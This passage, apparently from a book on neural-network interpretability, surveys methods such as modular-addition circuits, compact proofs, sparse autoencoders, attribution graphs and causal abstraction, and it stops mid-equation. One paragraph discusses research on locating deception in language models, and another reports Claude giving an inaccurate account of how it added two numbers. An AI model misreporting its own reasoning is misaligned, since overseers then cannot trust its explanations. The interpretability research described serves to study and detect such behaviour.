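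The simulated 6502 was an almost perfect model of the chip, but a researcher could have it without understanding the chip. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta worries that neuroscientists who use complex models face a general trade-off between prediction and understanding. For example, an older method of decoding arm movements from brain activity treats each cell's activity as a vote for that cell's preferred direction. The method is easy to follow but relies on false assumptions. Neural networks trained for the same task are more accurate but much harder to understand.

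Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, answer that scientists want to understand phenomena, and that how easy a model is to understand is a different matter. In their example, a quantity y depends on five factors. Bob's model adds the first two, which he can do perfectly in his head. Alice's model includes all five, but she muddles the weights and always forgets the last factor. Suppose that

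y = 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

and every factor is 10. Then y is 27. Bob predicts 20, and Alice predicts 26 if her only mistake is to forget f₅. If someone doubles f₃, y rises to 34 and Alice predicts 33, but Bob still predicts 20. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she understands y better.

The example shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. But Alice's model is simple enough for her to estimate y in her head, which nobody can do with a network of millions of weights. If she had only a machine that printed y, she could predict it perfectly without knowing why it changed. Crook and Kästner would not call that full understanding, which they think also requires making rough predictions without exact calculation, answering a wide range of questions, and saying how to control the phenomenon. They accept that only experience will show whether researchers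 can learn this much from complex models.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, distinguish explaining something from making it easy to understand. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people can understand more easily.

### Five ways to test an explanation

Ylikoski regards understanding as an ability rather than a feeling, which suggests testing it by what people can do.

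One test is whether researchers can predict new cases. This exposes explanations that fit only the data they were based on, especially if researchers write down their predictions in advance, as *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends. But a barometer predicts storms, and the model Centaur predicts people's choices, without telling us what produces them. Researchers can also fail the test despite understanding the mechanism. Physicists know how a die bounces but can't predict the roll, because they can't measure the throw precisely enough.

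Predicting the effects of interventions is a harder test, and the barometer would fail it. But researchers could pass by looking up results they already have. After disabling each transistor in the 6502 in turn, Jonas and Kording could say what would happen if any one of them failed in the same way during the same three games. Their results would not cover failures of two transistors at once, and there are more than six million pairs. Someone who understands the adder can work out the effects of many such faults without looking them up. For example, if a fault loses the carry into the eights column, 7 + 1 will give 0 but 8 + 1 will still give 9. The test therefore needs to use interventions that nobody has tried.

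Lazebnik's test of understanding is whether someone can repair the system. The test is practical and hard to fake when the fault is unfamiliar, but a mechanic can also pass it without understanding, by swapping parts until the radio plays. And people may understand a fault long before they can repair it. In 1957 Vernon Ingram traced sickle-cell disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin, but US regulators did not approve the first gene therapies for it until 2023.

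We might instead ask people to build the mechanism. This shows whether their explanation leaves out anything essential, but only if they work from it. The team that simulated the 6502 copied its wiring from photographs, so they could have reproduced an adder without recognising one. Engineers can similarly train a neural network without recognising the mechanisms inside it. Even a device built from a genuine explanation may do the job differently from the original, as an electronic cash register does the job of a mechanical one.

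A lookup table, a copy of the system or a trained model can pass any of these four tests if nobody checks how it does so. A stricter test would be to give the written explanation to someone who has never seen the system and ask her to predict the effects of new interventions from the explanation alone. This would also test whether the explanation is intelligible, though she might fail only because she lacked the necessary background.

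Recovering a known answer tests the method rather than a particular explanation. Researchers can check whether the result is right, as Jonas and Kording did, and as others do with neural networks whose algorithm they chose in advance. But researchers can find an adder more easily when they know there is one, and a method refined on known systems may work only on similar systems. Researchers should therefore commit to an explanation before they learn the answer, and the test system should resemble the one they eventually want to understand.

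## Has any neural network been understood completely?

Jonas and Kording could check their results against a list of the chip's real parts, but researchers who study a trained neural network usually have no such list. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, has produced detailed explanations of several small networks. However, the largest network that researchers claim to understand by one strict standard has only 32 weights.

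### Why knowing every weight is not enough

Given a network's weights and enough time, we could calculate its answer to any question by hand, but we still might not know whether it works the answer out or has memorised it. A weight explains little until we know what the two units it connects represent.

A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents internally. Many units respond to several unrelated features, so researchers can't explain a network just by giving each unit one label. This may be because networks often represent a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many units. Suppose French text sets two units to 0.6 and 0.8, and legal text sets them to 0.8 and −0.6. A French contract then sets them to the sums, 1.4 and 0.2. The first unit responds to both French and law, so it has no simple label, but we can recover each feature exactly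 from a weighted sum of the two units. Networks may also store more features than they have units by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with a neutral value, such as zero or its average, to see whether the behaviour depends on it. If a proposed circuit is right, ablating everything else should leave the behaviour intact, and ablating the circuit should destroy it. These tests are meant to measure faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches the computation the network performs.

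### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Clocks add modulo 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. A transformer handles its input as a row of symbols, here a, b and an equals sign. Components called attention heads move information between symbols, and neurons then process it. This transformer had four heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. It scored every possible answer c and chose the one with the highest score.

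The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Such a late jump from memorising to generalising is known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds:

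1. It places each number on a circle, representing a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It does the same for b.
2. It combines these to find the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar rule for the sine.
3. It gives each answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder.
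4. It does this on several circles, with different values of k, and adds up the scores.

We can check the third step with a smaller modulus. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1, the scores are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(3 + 4 − c)/5) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score is at c = 2, which is right, since 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a small error could make the network output a wrong answer. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

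Both the network's weights and interventions on its activity support this account. The part of the network that turns neuron activity into scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula that involves only one circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of all 433 with these formulas, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose by only 3 per cent. When they kept only the five circles' waves in the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the other waves had been adding to the error. When they removed the ten patterns from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than random guessing.

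The explanation also revealed that the network was gradually building the circuit for addition between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, even though its answers on new pairs did not improve during that time. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. That claim is fair for the algorithm itself, but 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and the cosine rule accounts for only 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

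### A similar network with a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention so that it did not depend on the input. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but then used the point halfway between the two numbers' positions, a procedure they call the Pizza.

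An ordinary clock face shows how. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, from 2 to 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by finding the line. But 11 and 5, which also add up to 4, are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. Every line passes through the centre, so this midpoint gives no information about the sum.

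The Pizza formula multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is near zero when a and b are nearly opposite. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and a network that uses the Pizza procedure should produce weak scores for them. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. The network then answered only 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly, and failed completely at certain distances between a and b. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With three circles, pairs that fail on one can succeed on another, and accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent.

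The Clock needs to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched abruptly from one procedure to the other. As with the owl and the gerbil, knowing the task was not enough to tell which procedure a system used.

Whether these count as different algorithms may depend on how finely we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task, but also notes how much the networks vary in detail. Some networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than transformers use.

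A network can also seem unintelligible because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a clear pattern appears if we first relabel each number by its logarithm. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 3 and 2⁴ = 1. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, and the answer is 2. The networks were adding on a circle, with the numbers arranged in order of their exponents.

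### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring an explanation by how much it helps prove that a network performs well. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and copies the number with the most weight to the output.

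We can prove how accurate a network is without this explanation by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but the explanation allows shorter proofs. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the others.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
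| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

An explanation therefore gets two scores, one for the length of the proof and one for how close the guarantee is to the true accuracy. We need the first because a lookup table of all the network's answers would pass many of the tests in the previous section, even though it amounts to the longest proof. We need the second because a short explanation that misdescribes the network gives a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of one type, the guarantee was closer to the true accuracy for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple pattern in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of this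 causal kind, however researchers arrived at it.

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume that the parts of the network left unexplained take whatever values would do the most harm, whereas in an ordinary ablation researchers set those parts to a neutral value. In a real network, small errors in different parts mostly cancel out, but there may be no short explanation of why they do. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the calculated error was far larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. Their network had only one layer, so the problem is likely to be much worse in large networks.

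### Can we fully understand 432 weights?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross's project, avoids these worst-case assumptions by asking for an estimate instead of a proof. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, with a definition of full understanding. An explanation must estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs. ARC then counts, in bits, how much the explanation leaves to chance. Each check the explanation depends on adds one bit if it could equally well have come out the other way. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits that training needed to select the weights.

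The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 weights. It takes two numbers and outputs which is the second largest (the smaller one), with about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation requires ten weights to have particular signs (10 bits), four of them to be larger or smaller than 1 in size (4 bits), four comparisons to come out a certain way (4 bits), and two pairs of quantities to match to within one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. Training probably had to supply about that many, since the quantities would be very unlikely to match so closely by chance. ARC therefore considers this network fully understood, and says it "more-or-less" understands a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers.

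The next network ARC worked on seriously has 432 weights and 16 neurons. It takes ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest. Three others compare the latest number with the largest of a set that leaves out at most one number. These maxima are useful because leaving out the largest of the ten numbers gives the second largest, while leaving out any other gives the largest. ARC used this idea to design a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its design, so the design did not explain the trained network.

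ARC's standard is stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues used, and not everyone will want to adopt it. An explanation must account for the network's accuracy, but a person doesn't have to be able to follow it. ARC hopes to have algorithms produce its estimates, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. Still, its results show how quickly the difficulty grows. ARC checked the smallest network by going through every case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps a network takes.

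### Circuits in language models

In 2022 Kevin Wang and his colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model released by OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In the circuit they found, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name. The circuit includes more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and they didn't explain what the neurons outside the attention heads contribute.

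Wang and his colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activity of the heads outside it with its average over similar sentences, which preserves anything those sentences have in common. If a head only signals that a name should come next, its average will still carry that signal, so the circuit can appear to work without that head. Ablation can also make an important head look unnecessary if other heads compensate, as they partly did when the researchers removed the heads that copy the name.

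Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found much smaller circuits, but in networks that OpenAI had trained to be easier to interpret. Training forced most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections. The networks learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced each part outside it with that part's average over all the training data. This is a harder test than Wang's because that average carries no information about the particular task.

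One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this has two neurons and two attention channels. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text. Each of the simplest circuits needs about half a dozen neurons and channels. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

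Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and another detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, the network should leave out the second bracket when a nested list is very long, because the same two opening brackets make up a smaller share of a longer text. Gao and colleagues tried this, and the network began to make that error. They also got it to add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. Long lists caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability too. The explanation correctly predicted the results of new experiments, which is strong evidence for it.

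The 2022 and 2025 circuits are not directly comparable, since both the networks and the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so the researchers do not expect to build or fully explain a leading model this way. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated the change, the ordinary network also became more likely to use the other type of quotation mark.

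It is less clear how much of a sparse network people can understand outside the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But Leo Gao has said that randomly picked neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated.

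### Stricter tests of a circuit

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, but not whether researchers are right about the parts inside it. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and his colleagues proposed in 2022, tests both. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs do not matter to a component. Researchers replace the component's activity with its activity on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For instance, if a channel represents only the type of quotation mark, they should be able to take its activity from any other text with double marks, whatever the subject. If performance drops, the channel was carrying something else as well. This tests conditional irrelevance, with the explanation supplying the upper-level variable.

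Gao and colleagues accept that they will need some version of causal scrubbing before they can be fully confident in their circuits. Gao has also written that every existing method still scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He supports the attempt to understand networks completely, and takes the zero as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress. Some existing circuits pass weaker but still demanding tests, so the zero doesn't mean that they explain nothing. But when researchers call a circuit faithful, we need to know which test they used.

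More than one explanation may also pass the same test. Wang's team required a circuit to be faithful, complete (with no relevant part missing) and minimal (with no unnecessary part). In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that the formal versions of these requirements can give strange results. Some incomplete circuits become complete when we remove parts, and even when a circuit meets all three requirements, a smaller one may meet them too.

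### Is finding circuits too hard for any computer?

Finding the smallest circuit by testing every subset of a network's components quickly becomes infeasible, since even 100 components have about 10³⁰ subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that for many versions of the problem, no method can be both fast and correct for every network unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. One such version is finding the smallest set of neurons that is enough to produce a network's output. Many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

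Some less ambitious problems are easy for a computer. It can quickly find neurons that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another, which is roughly how physiologists looked for the grandmother cell. It can also quickly find a sufficient circuit with at least one indispensable neuron, though the circuit may include many unnecessary ones.

If the conjecture is true, these results rule out a fast, general-purpose program that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network. But they apply to the worst case over every network that someone could construct, and the proofs concern simple layered networks without attention. They do not rule out a method that works on most of the networks that training produces. Delivery companies routinely find good routes even though finding the shortest one is a hard problem in the same sense. Researchers can also make the search easier by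 choosing what to train, as Gao and colleagues did. And they may not need the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues never showed that theirs was the smallest, and their explanation does not depend on it.

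## At which level should large language models be explained?

Leading language models have far too many weights for anyone to analyze case by case, as ARC did with its 10-weight network, so researchers have to decide what kind of description to look for. A modest skill, predicting line breaks, illustrates the choices. Many text files have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a language model that continues such a file has to predict where each line will end. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Each row of this table gives a different explanation of how the model predicts the same line breaks.

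| What we describe | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Weights | Billions of stored numbers turn the text so far into a probability that the line ends here. |
| Features and circuits | Some features are active when the line has reached a certain range of lengths, and attention heads compare them with features for the maximum width. |
| Geometry | The activity for successive lengths lies along a curve, and attention heads rotate the curve to compare the length with the width. |
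| Algorithm | Subtract the length so far from the width, and start a new line if the next word will not fit. |
| Task | Continue the text in lines of the same width. |
| Training | The training text included many files with fixed widths, so predicting line breaks reduced the model's error. |

Suppose the width is 40 characters and the line already has 35. The word "garden" and the space before it need seven more, which makes 42, so the model should start a new line.

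These descriptions are related in several different ways, so they do not form a single hierarchy. A circuit's weights are its parts, while the task and the algorithm are different levels in Marr's scheme. Features and geometry are two ways to describe the same activity. We can list which features are active and how strongly, or say how far along the curve the activity lies. The last row describes how the skill developed rather than how it works.

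### Marr's levels in a language model

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that every interpretability study should state which of Marr's levels its main claim concerns. For line breaks, the task and the algorithm are easy to state, but it is harder to decide what belongs at the hardware level. The paper places attention heads and neurons there, although these are parts of a program that can run on many kinds of chip. Marr's earlier scheme of four levels fits better, because it separates the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the physical device. We can then leave out the chips, since moving a model to a different chip changes little except rounding errors.

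The comparison with brains fails for hardware, because neuroscientists have reasons to study it that mostly don't apply to interpretability researchers. In the barn owl, nerve fibres delay signals by an amount that depends on the fibre's length, and this delay is part of the computation. Learning also physically changes the brain, whereas training a language model leaves the chips as they were.

He and colleagues apply the levels to deception, where the task is much harder to state than it is for line breaks, which anyone can check by counting characters. At the computational level, they ask what counts as lying for an AI system, and what in its input and internal state determines whether it lies. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and at the level of implementation, which layers and heads are involved. They found that most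 research had concentrated on implementation. But researchers who have not decided what counts as a lie cannot tell whether a circuit they have found is for lying or for writing fiction.

### What sparse autoencoders capture

To explain a model by its features, researchers first have to find them. Because of superposition, individual neurons are a poor guide. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity x as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list:

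x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern of activity across many units, and each f is the strength of that pattern, which is zero for nearly all of them at any moment. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

(squared error in x) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few patterns, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each pattern by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

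In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers fixed this feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. So at least some features causally affect what the model writes.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that the method leaves out a lot. To measure the loss, researchers can replace a model's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's approximation and see how much worse its predictions become. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million patterns, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of the computation. Bushnaq knew of no better result, and guessed that for most autoencoders the figure was between 1 and 10 per cent.

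Papers often reported a more favourable number, the share of the loss "recovered". Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the autoencoder and to 13 if we set the whole layer to zero. The autoencoder has recovered (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 per cent. But Jared Kaplan and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that loss is roughly proportional to training computation to the power −0.05. By that rule, a model with a loss of 2 needs about 3,300 (1.5²⁰) times as much training computation as one with a loss of 3.

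In 2025 Adam Karvonen found that briefly training the autoencoder further to preserve the model's predictions removes 20 to 50 per cent of the added loss. If this halved the added loss in GPT-4, Kaplan's rule implies that the model would still perform as if it had been trained with only about 30 per cent of the computation.

Other problems concern the features themselves. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with different random starting weights on the same activity in Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features matched. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that features were often vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers trained on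 a model's raw activity detected harmful requests better than those using autoencoder features, and gave work on autoencoders a lower priority.

Bushnaq also doubts that a single list of features can suit every circuit in a model. A model might represent 1,000 animals as different mixtures of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit retrieves facts about elephants, and another uses furriness to predict allergies. If our list contains the animals, the elephant circuit is simple, but the allergy circuit needs up to 1,000 connections. If it contains the attributes instead, the allergy circuit is simple and the elephant circuit needs 50. If we include both, we count the same activity twice. Other researchers replied that a model which represents an elephant only as a mixture of attributes has no separate concept of an elephant. Even so, a circuit may respond to that mixture, and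 we would want a short description of it. This is a practical form of the variables problem, in which the variables we allow determine which explanation is better.

### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

A list of features does not show how they interact. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace the steps between features for one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of sparse features that imitate the neurons' effects on later layers.
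2. They run one prompt, keep the attention heads' choices of where to look exactly as they were, and add a correction for whatever the features miss.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the small contributions.
4. They change the corresponding activity in the original model to check the graph's predictions.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

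Claude added 36 and 59 in a more surprising way. One group of features estimated the total roughly, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, which shows that a model's account of its own algorithm can be wrong.

Anthropic said that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from these successes. The graphs also don't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. For some behaviours, that explanation may be most of what we want to know.

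### The words a model is ready to say

A coarser description may be enough for some questions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model could put into words at each stage of its processing. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each layer, the researchers calculated

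J = average of (change in final-layer activity ÷ small change in this layer's activity),

over 1,000 texts and over the current and all later positions in each text. J is a table of numbers, because both layers have many units. The model already has a fixed rule for turning final-layer activity into a score for each token, and combining this rule with J gives a direction in the earlier layer for every token. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that a few of these directions can account for, usually 25 at most, the J-space.

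Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though not in the question or the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70 per cent of 50 questions of this type.

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity. To test whether the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to measure the model's activity for each unspoken concept, then split that activity into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they held the concept's J-space part fixed. For these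 questions, the outside part is therefore close to conditionally irrelevant.

The J-space is quite relevant to line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same kind of text with different instructions, and replaced every number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows one passage.

| Instruction | Numbers in the J-space? | Effect of the exchange |
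|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | No | None, and the lines end in the same place |
| Give the character count | Yes | The answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | Yes, at more positions | The answer changes from F to S |

The results were similar across 11 passages. The model uses the character count in all three cases, but a description in terms of words it could output explains only the last two. We need the features or the curve to explain the line breaks. So no single level is right for the whole model, even when the behaviours depend on the same information.

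The method covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. In a broader test, the researchers made the same swap in prompts asking for different facts about a country, month, animal or number, and only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Anthropic's summary reports that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when researchers blocked the J-space, but the paper reports only that the model struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

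Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory to comment. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accept many of the parallels but describe several differences:

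- In the brain, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity. Later analyses found a similar all-or-none switch in the J-space when the evidence was ambiguous, but Dehaene and Naccache think this still needs a full demonstration.
- The J-space can hold about 25 tokens, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Many of the tokens overlap in meaning, however, and a later analysis counted about six distinct ideas.
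- The theory predicts brain cells specialised for the workspace. The J-space uses the same units as everything else.
- Brain areas sustain the workspace by sending signals back and forth. A language model's activity passes through the layers in one direction for each token.

The similarities are mostly in what the system does rather than in the mechanism, where most of these differences lie. A neuroscientist could therefore adapt J-space experiments to study the brain, or brain experiments to study the J-space, without assuming that the circuits are alike.

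### When does an algorithm describe a network?

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the J-space at successively later layers. This suggests a simple algorithm in which the model adds the first two numbers to get S, multiplies S by the third, and adds the fourth. But the model might instead calculate 4 × 2 and 17 × 2 separately, which would give the same answer without using S.

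Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and his colleagues have developed since 2021, gives a test. We propose a translation τ from states of the network to values of the variables in the algorithm. The algorithm is a correct abstraction of the network if

τ(network after an intervention) = algorithm after τ(that intervention).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Suppose we run a second prompt, (10 + 20) × 2 + 7, and copy the activity we think represents S into the network's run on the first prompt. In the algorithm, this sets S to 30, so the answer should be 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. If the network also outputs 67, and similar swaps work for other numbers, we have evidence that it uses S. The network's answers without swaps could not have shown this, because both algorithms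 always give the same answers.

τ is hard to find because the activity for S is usually spread over many units, so researchers train a translation to find that activity. In 2025 Denis Sutter and his colleagues proved that if τ can be any function, then under mild assumptions almost any network matches any algorithm. They also took language models with random weights, which could not complete a sentence with the right name, and trained flexible translations that matched the models perfectly to an algorithm for that task.

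This is possible because a network's activity often contains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input from that activity, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activity that produces the required output. The translation then performs the computation that we attribute to the network. Anderson's proof about mental imagery relied on a similar freedom.

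Even without such elaborate translations, one network can have several explanations. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and his colleagues trained small networks on logical tasks, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They searched the possible circuits and found many that reproduced a network's outputs exactly. A single circuit could also have many interpretations that fitted its activity. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively, so a more thorough search would not have narrowed the explanations to one.

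The most common restriction researchers have suggested is to allow only linear translations, in which a variable corresponds to a direction or a flat subspace of the activity. This prevents the translation from doing much computation itself, but networks may not represent every variable linearly. If we allow only one direction per variable, we could miss the curve that Claude uses for line length.

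Researchers can also fit the translation on some inputs and test it on very different ones. This exposes a translation that has memorised the answers, but not one that has itself learned to do the task. Another check is to fit the same kind of translation to an untrained network. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of how that network works. Researchers can also count the translation as part of the explanation and prefer the shortest total, just as compact proofs penalise length. Gurnee and colleagues avoid much of the problem by calculating their directions from average effects on the output before choosing an algorithm to test.

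Méloux and his colleagues also ask whether we need a unique explanation. If two explanations make the same correct predictions about every intervention we care about, we can use either. But if they disagree about an intervention that nobody has tried, we should try it before choosing.

### Explaining the training instead

Perhaps we should explain how a network learned instead of what it learned. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued for this in a 2019 paper on what it means to understand a neural network. A programmer can write, in fewer than 100 lines of code, a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and there may be no short description of what they do. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that the same was true of brains, and that neuroscientists would find the rules of learning and development easier to understand than the resulting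 connections.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this theory is now taking shape, and calls it "learning mechanics". The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics would predict averages and other coarse quantities, such as how a model's error falls as the model grows, and deliberately leave out most of the detail.

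Among their evidence is a growing number of simple networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly. Consider a network with just two weights in a row, a and b. It multiplies its input by ab, and the correct multiplier is s. For an input of 1, training reduces ½(s − ab)² by changing each weight at a rate that depends on the other:

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

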